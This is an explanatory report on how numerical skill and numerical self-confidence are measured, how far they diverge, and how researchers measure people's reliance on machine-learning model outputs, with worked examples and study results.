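# Numerical Skill, Numerical Self-Confidence and Reliance on Model Outputs

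## What are numerical skill, numerical self-confidence and reliance, and how are they measured?

Many machine-learning models give their results as numbers, and people differ in how well they handle numbers. For example, a doctor might show a patient a model's prediction that her ten-year risk of heart disease is 12%, along with a note that the model has an accuracy of 85%. The patient's numerical skill is her ability to work with those figures, for instance by seeing that about 12 of every 100 people like her will develop heart disease within ten years. Her numerical self-confidence is how good she thinks she is with numbers. Her reliance on the model is whether she acts on its output, for instance by starting tablets that she would otherwise have refused.

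Psychologists treat numerical skill, numerical self-confidence and reliance as separate. Numerical skill is the ability to understand and use numbers. In *Numeracy, gist, literal thinking and the value of nothing in decision making*, Reyna and Brainerd call performance on problems with right and wrong answers objective numeracy. Numerical self-confidence is a person's belief in their own ability with numbers. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate themselves, and many call it subjective numeracy or numeric self-efficacy. Reliance is acting on a model's output, and the evidence for it is what people do. Having one of these does not guarantee another. A patient may convert percentages easily and still think she is hopeless at maths, or she may take tablets without understanding the figures she was given about them.

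### Tests of numerical skill

A numeracy test looks like a short school exam. Decision researchers mostly use tests of probabilities and proportions, a part of numeracy that Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring Risk Literacy*, call statistical numeracy. According to *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* (Ghazal, Cokely and Garcia-Retamero, 2014), Schwartz and colleagues wrote a three-question test in 1997 for a study of how women understood the benefit of mammography. Lipkus and colleagues kept those questions in 2001 and added eight more about the chance of getting a disease. Okamoto, Kyutoku and colleagues (2012) print all eleven in *Health numeracy in Japan*, with the lottery prizes in yen. Cokely and colleagues devised the Berlin Numeracy Test, which has four harder questions. All three tests give one point for each right answer.

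| Test | Questions | Score | Average time | Sample question (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | 3 | 0–3 | 1.2 minutes | The chance of winning a car in a lottery is 1 in 1,000. What percentage of tickets win a car? (0.1%) |
| Lipkus | 11 | 0–11 | 4.5 minutes | If the chance of getting a disease is 10%, how many people out of 1,000 would get it? (100) |
| Berlin, paper form | 4 | 0–4 | 4.3 minutes | Throw a five-sided die 50 times. On average, how many throws show an odd number? (30) |

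The times come from 300 people whom Cokely and colleagues tested in Berlin, most of them current or former students. Everyone scored at least 5 out of 11 on the Lipkus test, and at least half scored 10 or more. When scores bunch at the top, the test cannot separate competent people from excellent ones, so Cokely and colleagues wanted a harder test. They tried 28 questions and chose four that split the group roughly in half at each step.

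One of the four questions concerns a forest in which 20% of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom is poisonous with a probability of 20%, any other mushroom with a probability of 5%, and the test-taker must give the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red. The easiest method is to count. Of 1,000 mushrooms, 200 are red, and 40 of those are poisonous. Of the other 800, 40 are also poisonous. So 40 of the 80 poisonous mushrooms are red, and the answer is 50%. A person could answer every Schwartz question correctly and still not know how to solve this one.

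The meaning of a Berlin score depends on which form of the test was used. On paper, a score of 3 means three right answers out of four. The adaptive computer version follows a right answer with a harder question and a wrong one with an easier question, and after two or three questions it places the person in one of four bands. On this version, a score of 3 means the third quarter from the bottom, relative to educated people. A one-question form, for when time is very short, only sorts people into an upper and a lower half.

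The Berlin test can be too hard for a general audience. When Cokely and colleagues gave the adaptive form to 1,612 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, 49% scored in the bottom band. For such samples, they recommend adding the three Schwartz questions, which gives a total score from 0 to 7. Research on reliance often uses similar samples. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow artificial-intelligence (AI) advice at the right moments, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. If many participants score near zero, the Berlin test cannot distinguish weak numerical skill from very weak skill.

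All three tests are also noisy. In the Berlin sample, their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the questions in a test hang together, was between 0.52 and 0.59, while test designers usually aim for 0.7. Cokely and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between two sittings of their test five days apart, which is far better, but it comes from about 13 people. This noise tends to shrink a test's correlation with anything else, so a weak link between skill and reliance may be partly due to the test being very short.

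Newer tests are designed to yield more information in the same few minutes. Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues, in *The Numeric Understanding Measures (NUM)*, estimated the difficulty of 66 questions. The easiest asked for 74% of 100 people, and the hardest asked what percentage of the broken pens in a box were red, given how often pens of each colour fail. They used such estimates to build an adaptive test in which each person answers four questions from a pool of 13.

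### Self-ratings of numerical ability

Numerical self-confidence is usually measured with the Subjective Numeracy Scale (SNS), which has eight questions and no sums. Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2007) narrowed 49 questions down to these eight in *Measuring numeracy without a math test*. Four are about ability, such as "How good are you at working with percentages?", with answers from 1 (not at all good) to 6 (extremely good). The other four are about preference, such as "How often do you find numerical information to be useful?", with answers from 1 (never) to 6 (very often). The score is the average of all eight answers, so it also runs from 1 to 6.

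That average combines ratings of ability with preferences for numerical information. Suppose the patient rates herself 5, 5, 4 and 4 on the ability questions but answers 3, 3, 2 and 2 on the preference questions, because she would rather hear her doctor describe the risk in words. Her SNS score is 3.5, about the middle of the scale, although her ability ratings alone average 4.5. Reyna and Brainerd therefore treat the two halves as separate measures. The ability half is the cleaner measure of confidence, so it is worth checking which half a study used.

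Researchers often use the SNS instead of a skill test for practical reasons. Among 703 people at two hospitals, Fagerlin and colleagues found that respondents took 24 seconds per SNS question and 31 per Lipkus question, and the SNS has fewer questions. Respondents also rated the SNS as less stressful and frustrating. Half of those who completed it volunteered for another study, compared with 8% of those who took the Lipkus test. The SNS also suits telephone and internet surveys, and people leave fewer questions blank. Its scores correlate with test scores, though imperfectly, so researchers who only want a rough control for numeracy have good reason to choose it.

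Using the SNS in place of a skill test is a problem when skill and confidence may have different effects. If an experimenter gave participants only the SNS and found that "more numerate" people followed a model less, the finding would be about people who think they are good with numbers. Reyna and Brainerd argue strongly that subjective numeracy is metacognition, meaning thought about one's own thinking, and not a form of numeracy. People judge their ability partly from memories of doing well or badly in maths, and partly from stereotypes about who is good at it. On this view, the SNS is still a sensible measure of self-belief, and the only mistake is using it to measure skill.

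Numerical self-confidence is a general belief that a person carries from one task to the next. Task confidence is how sure someone is of one particular answer or judgement. Researchers ask for it right after the answer, for example as a percentage from 0 to 100. The patient might rate herself highly on fractions and percentages but be unsure of her guess about her own heart, since she knows no cardiology. "Self-efficacy" in a paper on numeracy means belief in one's ability with numbers, but Raees and Papangelis use it for people's sense that they can make a decision without advice.

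### Measures that overlap with skill and confidence

The same studies use several other questionnaires and tests that are easily mistaken for measures of numerical skill or confidence. The Cognitive Reflection Test is the hardest to distinguish from such measures. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced it as a three-question measure of the ability or disposition to think again and resist the first answer that comes to mind. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker must find the price of the ball. Most readers will be tempted to answer 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

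Answering reflection-test questions correctly takes a second look as well as some arithmetic, and researchers disagree about whether to count them as part of numerical skill. Rolison, Morsanyi and Peters (2020), in *Understanding Health Risk Comprehension*, added three of them to the eleven Lipkus questions to make a 14-point test of numerical skill, partly because the Lipkus questions alone are too easy. Cokely and colleagues kept the reflection test separate and checked whether the Berlin test could predict people's grasp of everyday risks beyond what the reflection test predicted. Either choice is defensible, but "objective numeracy" may include much more reflection in one paper than in another.

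Need for cognition is the tendency to engage in effortful thinking and to enjoy it. Researchers measure it by self-report. It has no particular connection with numbers, so a person can love crosswords or legal argument and avoid percentages. Maths anxiety is tension, fear or apprehension about numerical tasks. The scale that Rolison and colleagues used has 13 items, such as "having to work with percentages". People rate each item from 1 (low anxiety) to 5 (high anxiety), and the score is the average. Anxious people tend to rate their own ability lower, but feeling anxious about numbers is different from believing that one is bad at them. An accountant may dread presenting figures at a meeting while knowing that she can do the sums.

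### Trust, reliance and weight on advice

Trust is an attitude towards a model, usually defined as an expectation that it will help in an uncertain situation. Researchers normally measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what people do with the model's output, and either can occur without the other. A clerk may distrust a fraud detector but follow it because company rules require it. A patient may say that she trusts a model and then not take the tablets it recommended. A study that finds higher trust ratings therefore hasn't shown any change in reliance.

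Experimenters commonly observe reliance with a judge–advisor design, in which the participant makes a decision alone, sees the model's advice, and then makes a final decision. Raees and Papangelis found a stepwise procedure like this in 20 of their 22 experiments. Other experiments show the advice from the start, which is closer to how people encounter many real systems but leaves no record of what the participant would have decided without help.

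If the answer is a number, the two decisions and the advice give a simple measure, the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the patient first guesses that her ten-year risk is 30%, then sees the model's 12% and revises her estimate to 21%. The weight on advice is (21 − 30) / (12 − 30), which is −9 / −18, or 0.5, because she moved halfway to the model's estimate. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 30% and 1 if she had adopted 12%. It is negative if she moves away from the advice, greater than 1 if she overshoots it, and undefined if her first guess equals the advice. Averages can also mislead, because a group mean of 0.5 may come from people who all moved halfway or from a group in which half ignored the model and half copied it.

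For decisions between categories, such as whether a scan shows disease, experimenters measure reliance with two fractions. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the model's advice, and the switch fraction is the share of decisions that people change after seeing that advice.

None of these measures reflects whether the advice was good. Overreliance means following a model when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both errors. These terms only make sense when an output can turn out right or wrong, as a prediction of "disease" or "no disease" can. One patient's outcome can't show whether a 12% risk was right, because the figure is consistent with her either falling ill or staying well.

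A doctor who accepts every diagnosis from a model with 85% accuracy will be right about 85 times in 100, which may well be better than she would do alone. In the other 15 or so cases, she overrelies on the model by accepting a wrong diagnosis. Her accuracy doesn't show that she can tell the model's good advice from its bad advice, an ability that Raees and Papangelis, following earlier work, require for appropriate reliance.

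Researchers can report different amounts of overreliance from the same decisions, depending on how they treat people who already agreed with the model. Suppose the doctor's first diagnosis was wrong, the model made the same mistake, and she kept her answer. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, this is overreliance because her final answer matched wrong advice. But nothing suggests that the advice influenced her. A newer approach therefore includes only cases where the first decision and the advice differ, with one ratio for correct switches to the model's answer and another for correct refusals to switch.

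## Are numerical skill and numerical self-confidence separate?

Numerical skill and numerical self-confidence are defined differently, and in practice they go together only moderately. If people's scores on the two matched closely, the SNS would be a quick and painless substitute for a numeracy test, and it would make little sense to ask whether skill or confidence leads people to follow a model. There is good evidence that the scores differ, but weaker evidence that skill and confidence each have effects of their own.

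### Correlation between self-ratings and test scores

*Despite high objective numeracy, lower numeric confidence* (Peters, Tompkins and colleagues, 2019) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 between numerical skill and numerical self-confidence. A correlation of 0 means that self-ratings have no linear relationship with test scores, and 1 means that the two rise together in a perfect straight line. Squaring 0.45 gives about 0.20, so the two measures share about 20% of their variation.

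It is easier to see what this means by counting people. Suppose 1,000 people take a numeracy test and the SNS, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve (strictly, a bivariate normal distribution). Take the 500 people in the upper half on skill. The fraction of them who are also in the upper half on confidence is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r = 0.45, this is 0.5 + 0.149, or about 0.65. So about 324 of the 500 are in the upper half on both measures, and the other 176, or 35%, are more skilled but less confident than the typical person. By symmetry, 35% of the less skilled half are in the upper half on confidence. If skill and confidence had no connection, both figures would be 50%.

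These comparisons are of rank. A skilled person in the lower half on confidence isn't necessarily wrong about her ability, because no SNS score is the correct one for a given test score. She might fairly rate herself 4 out of 6 while most other people rate themselves 5.

The correlation also depends on the skill test. In *Should Health Numeracy Be Assessed Objectively or Subjectively?* (2016), Dolan, Cherkasky and colleagues gave 673 people the SNS and one of five skill tests, and found correlations from 0.19 to 0.44. Their earlier conference abstract, *Should Numeracy Be Measured Objectively or Subjectively?* (2014), reports the correlation for each test. *Examining the Factor Structure of Objective Health Literacy and Numeracy Scales* (Moriishi, Takano and colleagues, 2026) has by far the largest sample.

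| Study | People | Skill test | Correlation with the SNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolison and colleagues, first experiment | 1,011 | Lipkus and reflection questions | 0.52 |
| Rolison and colleagues, second experiment | 940 | Lipkus and reflection questions | 0.42 |
| Moriishi and colleagues | 16,097 | 19 questions from four tests | 0.45 |
| Dolan and colleagues | 113 | General Health Numeracy Test, six questions | 0.44 |
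| Dolan and colleagues | 152 | Lipkus | 0.38 |
| Dolan and colleagues | 124 | Numeracy Understanding in Medicine, short form | 0.35 |
| Dolan and colleagues | 108 | Weller (a shortened numeracy scale) | 0.20 |
| Dolan and colleagues | 182 | Berlin | 0.19 |

The highest correlation between skill and confidence in this literature is 0.68. According to Rolison and colleagues, Fagerlin and colleagues relied on it when they proposed that self-ratings could replace tests. Under the formula above, 26% of the more skilled half would fall in the less confident half at a correlation of 0.68. At 0.19, 44% would, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

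The low figure for the Berlin test has several plausible explanations. The SNS asks about fractions and percentages, and a person may be good at both but unable to work out the share of poisonous mushrooms that are red. The Berlin test is so hard that low scorers differ little in their scores, which leaves little for self-ratings to match. Dolan and colleagues also gave each test to a different group of fewer than 200 people, so chance will account for some of the spread between 0.19 and 0.44.

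Noise in the measures accounts for part of the gap between 0.45 and 1. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. In the first experiment by Rolison and colleagues, Cronbach's alpha was 0.80 for the skill test and 0.87 for the SNS, so the correction raises the correlation from 0.52 to 0.52 / √(0.80 × 0.87), or about 0.62. In their second experiment, it raises the correlation from 0.42 to 0.53. Both corrected correlations are still well below 1, the value one would expect if the two measures captured the same thing.

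In the Japanese study, Moriishi and colleagues also tested participants' knowledge of medical words, and the scores correlated 0.63 with tested numerical skill. Medical vocabulary therefore predicted numerical skill better than participants' own ratings on the SNS did. The comparison slightly favors the vocabulary test, because tired or careless participants do badly on any test, which raises the correlation between test scores. Half of the SNS also measures preference rather than ability.

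Moriishi and colleagues conclude that tested and self-rated measures should count as independent constructs. Their factor analysis, a method for finding which questions people tend to get right or wrong together, covered only the test questions, so only the modest correlations support separating the SNS from the tests. They also cite *Examining the Interrelations Among Objective and Subjective Health Literacy and Numeracy*, in which Waters, Biddle and colleagues assessed both kinds of measure and judged them related but distinct.

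### Using self-ratings to find people with low skill

A clinic may want to know which patients will struggle with a statement such as "your ten-year risk is 12%". Asking patients how good they are with numbers would be less awkward than giving them a maths test. Whether this works depends on how many of the patients who will struggle rate themselves as poor with numbers.

A correlation of 0.45 is poor for this purpose. Suppose the clinic wants to find the 250 patients with the lowest skill out of 1,000, so it picks the 250 with the lowest self-ratings. If the scores follow the same bell curves as before, only about 114 of those it picks will be among the 250 with the lowest skill. The clinic will miss the other 136 and offer extra help to 136 patients who don't need it. The self-rating therefore has a sensitivity of about 45% (the share of low-skill patients it identifies) and a specificity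 of about 82% (the share of other patients it correctly excludes).

Studies of actual patients and survey respondents support the same conclusion. Reviewing earlier work, Rolison and colleagues report that self-rating scales have low sensitivity and specificity as measures of skill, meaning that many people are over- or underconfident. *Brief screening items to identify spanish-speaking adults with limited health literacy* (Singh, Coyne and Wallace, 2015) tested single screening questions on 151 adults in Columbus, Ohio, and compared their answers with scores on the Newest Vital Sign, a six-question test about the nutrition label on a tub of ice cream. About 60% of the participants got at most one of the six questions right.

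Singh and colleagues summarised each screening question with the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person with low skill gives a less confident answer than a randomly chosen person without low skill, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The best of the three numeracy questions, about how easy or hard people found it to understand medical statistics, had an area of 0.71 for detecting the lowest scorers (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.83). The other two, about discomfort with numbers and dependence on them, were close to 0.5. A question about filling in medical forms, which doesn't mention numbers, did slightly better than any of the three.

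This was a small study of single questions, and the full SNS would probably do better. The test may also have misclassified people, since many participants had trouble reading the nutrition label. Someone who could do the sums but didn't know where to find the calories would have looked innumerate.

There is a reasonable case for using the Subjective Numeracy Scale (SNS), a self-rating, in place of a test. In *Subjective numeracy scale as a tool for assessing statistical numeracy* (2013), Rolison, Wood and colleagues studied 526 adults aged 18 to 93 and recommended the SNS as an effective tool for assessing numeracy across age groups. Among people aged 70 or over, it correlated 0.51 with tested skill, although the confidence interval ran from 0.32 to 0.66. Tests are also more stressful for older patients, which strengthens the practical case for the SNS. But a correlation of 0.51 is better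 suited to comparing large groups than to sorting individuals. A researcher could use the SNS to check whether two groups of 500 people are roughly equal in numeracy, but a doctor shouldn't use it to decide whether a particular patient can follow a percentage.

### Separate links to comprehension and behaviour

If skill and confidence are separate in a way that matters, each should predict something that the other does not. Rolison and colleagues examined this with risk comprehension, the ability to interpret figures about risks and benefits. Participants filled in the SNS, answered 12 risk questions, and then took the skill test. One question described a hospital procedure after which 10 in every 30 patients need further treatment. The last five patients had needed none, and participants had to choose the most likely outcome for the next one. The right answer is no further treatment, because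 the next patient has a two-in-three chance of needing none, whatever happened to the previous five.

In the first experiment, numerical skill and numerical self-confidence each predicted the number of right answers when the analysis held the other constant, along with age, sex, education and anxiety. Skill was a much stronger predictor, even after adjusting for the different lengths of the two scales. An increase of one standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) in skill went with about 1.4 more right answers out of 12, compared with about 0.3 more for confidence. In the second experiment, the figures were about 1.2 and 0.2. The pattern was the same whether participants answered medical questions or, as half of them did, questions with the same numbers about other topics, such as a toy shop's chance of making a profit.

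Rolison and colleagues also used a path analysis to estimate how much of the link between maths anxiety and poor comprehension ran through numerical skill and how much through confidence. In the first experiment, about 71% ran through lower skill and 23% through lower confidence. The remaining 6% ran through both in sequence, with lower skill going along with lower confidence, and lower confidence with poorer comprehension. So skill predicted comprehension directly and also, to a small extent, through confidence. The researchers explain this by saying that success with numbers makes people surer of their ability, and surer people try harder and give up less easily. They acknowledge that the data can't rule out the opposite order, in which self-doubt makes people do worse on the skill test.

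The small contribution of confidence may also partly reflect skill, because a 14-question test misses some of what people can do and a self-rating may capture part of what it misses. Suppose two patients both score 10, but one of them is better with numbers and knows it. She will rate herself higher and understand risks better, and the analysis will attribute her better understanding to confidence when it comes from skill.

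The published correlations allow a rough check on how much this matters. In both experiments, among people with the same skill score, those one standard deviation higher in confidence scored about 0.12 standard deviations higher in comprehension. Correcting the skill test for the noise implied by its alpha (0.80 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second) reduces that difference to about zero in both. The correction may be too severe, because alpha can understate the reliability of a test that mixes different kinds of question. Neither estimate accounts for sex, education or anxiety, which the full analysis included. Still, the contribution of confidence is small enough that ordinary measurement error could explain it.

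Outcomes that are related to only one of the two measures are stronger evidence that the measures are separate. Peters, Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues (2017), in *Improving numeracy through values affirmation enhances decision and STEM outcomes*, cite an earlier finding that people with higher self-ratings were willing to pay more for genetic screening results, which contain a lot of numbers, but people with higher test scores were not. If the self-rating were only a noisy measure of skill, the skill test should have predicted willingness to pay at least as well.

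There are similar differences in health. In earlier research that Peters and colleagues (2019) review, less skilled people were 40% more likely to have a chronic disease than more skilled people with the same confidence. Less confident people rated their physical and mental health lower than more confident people with the same skill did. Some of this second difference may reflect how people fill in questionnaires, since a patient who rates her maths harshly may also rate her health harshly. The same habit could explain why, in the Japanese data, the SNS correlated 0.19 with how physically active people said their lifestyle was, compared with 0.05 for tested skill.

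Peters and Bjälkebring (2015) argued in *Multiple numeric competencies* that people's various abilities and attitudes with numbers affect decisions through different psychological processes. Peters and colleagues (2017) describe the argument as linking tested skill to doing calculations and recognising risks, and self-rated numeracy to motivation, confidence and good feelings about numbers. On this account, a patient needs skill to work out what a 12% risk means, but also some confidence to bother reading the figures. Consistent with this, *Math Anxiety and Metacognition* reports that people with higher self-ratings were more confident even on a task that used letters instead of numbers, although they did no better on it.

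Peters and Bjälkebring also tested how precisely people could place numbers on a line from 0 to 1,000, which is closer to a sense of size than to calculation. Thompson, Taber and colleagues (2021), in *Math Predictors of Numeric Health and Non-Health Decision-Making Problems*, suspected that this task was too easy to separate adults. They asked people to place fractions and numbers up to a billion instead, and added tests of fraction comparison and multi-step arithmetic. Among 90 online workers solving medical decision problems, fraction comparison, multi-step arithmetic and maths anxiety were the best predictors of accuracy, ahead of the SNS and a standard numeracy test. With 90 people and so many predictors, the ranking could easily change in another sample. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that one skill score and one confidence score cover everything that matters about how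 a person deals with numbers.

### The values-affirmation experiment

The clearest way to separate numerical skill from numerical self-confidence would be an experiment that changed one and left the other alone. An experiment that Peters and colleagues reported in 2017 comes closest. They ran it in a statistics course that psychology students at Ohio State University had to pass to continue with their major. Courses like this can wear down students' belief in their own ability, and they tested whether a short writing exercise would protect it.

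The exercise is called values affirmation. Psychologists who use it think people cope better with a threat to their self-image, such as a bad mark, after reminding themselves of what they care about. The 221 students who took part had an average age of about 21, and 75% were women. They ranked six values, including family and friends, religion, art and the pursuit of knowledge. Peters and colleagues then randomly assigned them to two groups. The 112 students in the affirmation group wrote about why their top value mattered to them. The 109 in the control group wrote about why their bottom value might matter to someone else. Both groups wrote for 10 to 15 minutes in the second week of term, and again shortly before the first midterm exam. The instructors didn't know which students were in which group.

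The students completed the SNS and a skill test at the start of the term and again just before finals week. The skill test had 32 usable questions, some plain arithmetic, such as 126 ÷ 42, and the rest mostly about probability. The table shows the average scores. The skill figures are averages of the two parts of the test, so they are about half of a student's total.

| Measure | Affirmation group, start → end | Control group, start → end | p-value for the difference in change |
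|---|---|---|---|
| SNS, all eight questions | 4.31 → 4.34 | 4.23 → 4.08 | 0.048 |
| SNS, ability half | 4.20 → 4.18 | 4.03 → 3.81 | 0.078 |
| SNS, preference half | 4.41 → 4.50 | 4.44 → 4.36 | 0.167 |
| Skill test | 11.14 → 11.92 | 10.66 → 10.71 | 0.072 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the exercise had no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. The difference on the full SNS just meets that standard. Self-ratings fell in the control group and held steady in the affirmation group, so the exercise seems to have prevented a loss of confidence more than it raised confidence.

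The result for skill is weaker. Students in the affirmation group got about 1.6 more questions right at the end of the term than at the start, compared with 0.1 more in the control group. The p-value for the difference between the groups was 0.072, and a simpler analysis of the total score gave 0.116, so neither analysis found a statistically significant effect of the exercise. Peters and colleagues emphasise that the improvement was significant in the affirmation group and not in the control group, but this doesn't test the difference between the groups.

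They also conclude that the exercise affected students' belief in their ability but not their preference for numbers. The averages give little support for this. Compared with the control group, the affirmation group gained almost as much on the preference half of the SNS (0.17 points) as on the ability half (0.20 points).

The experiment can't show whether confidence affected skill or skill affected confidence. The exercise may have changed both, and Peters and colleagues measured them only at the start and end of the term. They compared two statistical models, and the one in which better skill led to higher self-ratings fitted the data better than the reverse. But the models used scores from the same end-of-term session, so they can't show which changed first. Peters and colleagues also suggest that the exercise might have reduced stress and lifted confidence early in the term, between the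 two measurements, and that skill and confidence might then have strengthened each other.

The skill scores may also partly reflect effort. At the end of the term, students in the control group spent less time on the arithmetic questions than those in the affirmation group, but the two groups spent equal time on a science quiz. So the control students may have known as much arithmetic as the others but not tried as hard.

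The control group provides some evidence that skill and confidence can change independently. These students became less confident with numbers over the term (p = 0.022), while their test scores stayed level. If the SNS reflected only skill, their SNS scores should have stayed level too. A better experiment would change confidence directly and track both measures over time. Rolison and colleagues suggest giving some people easy maths problems and others hard ones, so that the first group feels more capable.

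### Is subjective numeracy a form of numeracy?

Researchers who accept all of these findings still disagree about what the SNS measures. Reyna and Brainerd class self-ratings as metacognition, not numeracy, and compare them to need for cognition. Psychologists don't count need for cognition as a kind of intelligence, because a person can enjoy hard thinking without being especially good at it. Similarly, a person can feel comfortable with percentages and still get them wrong.

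Reyna and Brainerd also note that self-ratings have biases that test scores do not. In many fields, people with low ability are more confident than their performance justifies, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. If the SNS measured a form of numeracy, some people would have more of it because they were unaware of their mistakes. Reyna and Brainerd still call the scale a useful proxy, since it correlates with skill and often predicts the same outcomes.

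Other researchers think of numeracy as a broader ability that includes an understanding of numbers and the habits of mind needed to use it. Ghazal and colleagues argue that good numeracy tests predict sound decisions because they measure mathematical competence together with metacognitive and self-regulated learning skills. A student who finishes the mushroom problem, doubts her answer and works it out again uses both kinds of skill. Reyna and Brainerd partly agree, accepting that confident people attempt more questions and can therefore score higher, and that ability without confidence is sometimes not enough for a good outcome. If nobody can show numerical skill without some confidence and self-control, it is natural to count those as parts of the skill.

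There is a good argument for a broader ability, but it doesn't support counting the SNS as a measure of numeracy. By metacognition, Ghazal and colleagues mean things people do while solving a problem, such as checking an answer or noticing that it looks wrong. The SNS measures people's general opinion of themselves before they see any problem. Someone may check her work carefully despite a low opinion of her ability, or never check it because her opinion is high. So numeracy can include metacognitive skill even if a high SNS score is no evidence of that skill.

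Whether skill and confidence are separate affects how researchers should analyse their data. If confidence were part of numeracy, researchers could reasonably add a person's SNS score to their test score to get a better measure of that ability. But if skill makes people more willing to follow a model's prediction and confidence makes them less willing, the two effects would cancel in the total, and researchers would conclude that numeracy makes no difference. Dolan and colleagues recommend measuring both until there is better evidence about which one matters. Keeping separate scores requires only eight more questions, which take a few minutes to answer.

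## What happens when people are more or less confident with numbers than their skill warrants?

Numerical skill and numerical self-confidence have a correlation of about 0.45, so many people could have one without the other. In 2019, Peters and colleagues counted these mismatches in a panel of 4,572 American adults. They classed people as skilled if they answered at least four of eight numeracy questions correctly, and as confident if they rated their own ability near the top of the scale. About 18% of the panel were skilled but not confident, and another 12% were confident but not skilled. These shares would change with different cut-offs, but mismatches are clearly common.

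### Why skill and confidence diverge

Experience may not bring confidence into line with skill. Peters and colleagues describe a loop in which solving problems makes people more confident, and confident people persist, learn more and solve more problems. The loop can also run backwards. A child who does badly in early tests may start to avoid maths, so she gets little practice and few chances to discover that she is better than she thinks.

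*Math Anxiety and Metacognition* cites evidence that repeated failure, negative feedback and lessons that stress speed and accuracy contribute to maths anxiety, and that parents' attitudes influence how competent children believe they are. A pupil who works slowly but gets the right answers could easily come out of such lessons underestimating their own skill.

Anxiety can keep confidence low. People can't directly observe how well they are doing on a problem, so they judge from cues such as how hard it feels and what they already believe about themselves. Someone who thinks she is terrible at maths may doubt a correct answer for that reason alone. Roughly 10% to 20% of adults have high maths anxiety, depending on the measure and the cut-off.

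Stereotypes may play a part too, but the evidence is indirect. In both experiments in *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, women were less confident than men on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, even with self-rated numeracy and anxiety held constant. On Sudoku puzzles with digits, women were slightly more confident than men. A stereotype that women are bad at maths could explain this if participants saw the reflection test as maths and the puzzles as a game, but the researchers didn't ask participants what they believed.

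Another cause of overconfidence is that wrong answers often feel right. A person who says that the ball costs 10 cents in the bat-and-ball question gets no hint that she is wrong. After she leaves school, nobody marks her work. If she underestimates the interest on a loan, she may blame the bank when she pays more than she expected. People can therefore make errors for years and still think highly of their ability.

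### The Dunning–Kruger effect

The best-known claim about misplaced confidence comes from the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger. In 1999, they reported tests of students' logic, grammar and sense of humour. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Dunning and Kruger argued that poor performers lack the skill they need to recognise a poor performance. For example, someone who can't solve the poisonous-mushroom problem will also struggle to see what is wrong with her solution.

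The Dunning–Kruger effect is that poor performers overestimate their results much more than good performers do. They still usually rate themselves below good performers, although people often take the effect to mean that the least able are the most confident.

Critics reply that most of this pattern would appear even if poor performers were no worse than others at judging their own skill. Their first explanation is regression to the mean. When two measures correlate imperfectly, people with extreme scores on one tend to have less extreme scores on the other. If skill and confidence have a correlation of r, people who are x standard deviations below average in skill will be, on average, only r × x standard deviations below average in confidence. At r = 0.45, people two standard deviations below average in skill will average 0.9 standard deviations below in confidence, so they will look overconfident.

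The critics' second point is that most people think they are better than average. Together, the two tendencies reproduce the shape of the Dunning–Kruger effect. Suppose people's rankings of themselves against their peers correlate 0.45 with their true skill, the scores follow the same bell curves as in the earlier examples, and every group ranks itself 15 percentile points higher than it otherwise would.

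| Quarter of true skill | Average true percentile | Self-ranking with regression only | Self-ranking with 15 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 34 | 49 |
| Second | 37.5 | 46 | 61 |
| Third | 62.5 | 54 | 69 |
| Top | 87.5 | 66 | 81 |

In the last column, the bottom quarter overestimates itself by about 36 points and the top quarter underestimates itself by only 6 or 7, even though everyone in this example is equally good at judging their own work. A weaker correlation or more self-flattery would raise the bottom quarter's self-ranking to the 62nd percentile that Dunning and Kruger found.

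This objection seriously weakens the claim that unskilled people have a special inability to see their own mistakes, but the mistakes are still real. A patient in the bottom quarter who thinks she is average will make decisions on that basis, whatever the reason for her belief. Regression to the mean also only describes a weak link between self-judgement and skill, and doesn't explain why the link is weak.

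Two large Dutch samples give some evidence about numerical skill in particular. Ghazal and colleagues told participants about a drug trial in which 80 of 800 people who did not take the drug died after a heart attack, compared with 16 of 100 who did. Participants rated how helpful the drug was and how confident they were in that rating. The drug did not help, since 16% of those who took it died, compared with 10% of those who did not. But anyone who compared only the number of deaths in each group would have thought it worked well.

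Less skilled participants were more often overconfident about this judgement. Among 3,990 newspaper readers, the overconfident share fell from 27% in the lowest band of the Berlin Numeracy Test to 8% in the highest. Among 1,418 people who took part through a national numeracy survey, it fell from 29% to 16%. Ghazal and colleagues sorted people by one test and measured overconfidence on a separate question, so bad luck on the test can't explain the result.

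But less skilled people were also wrong about the drug more often, so the same level of confidence would more often have been too high. A better test of self-knowledge is whether people were surer when they were right. Among the newspaper readers, accuracy and confidence shared 3% of their variation in the lowest band and 8% in the highest, which fits Dunning and Kruger's explanation. In the second sample, they shared 4% in both bands. In these data, low skill goes with more overconfidence, but there is only poor evidence that unskilled people are worse at telling their good answers from their bad ones.

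Ghazal and colleagues also cite an older survey in which 70% of people called themselves good with numbers, but only 2% of those people answered three numeracy questions correctly. These figures don't necessarily show overconfidence, because a person can reasonably call herself good with numbers without expecting a perfect score on a test.

### Self-ratings, maths anxiety and overconfidence

*Math Anxiety and Metacognition* suggests that people who rate themselves highly on the ability half of the SNS are not usually overconfident, so their ratings are not a quick way to identify overconfidence. The researchers measured overconfidence as a person's average confidence minus the percentage of questions they got right. Someone who solves 12 of 18 puzzles (67%) with an average confidence of 80% is overconfident by 13 points.

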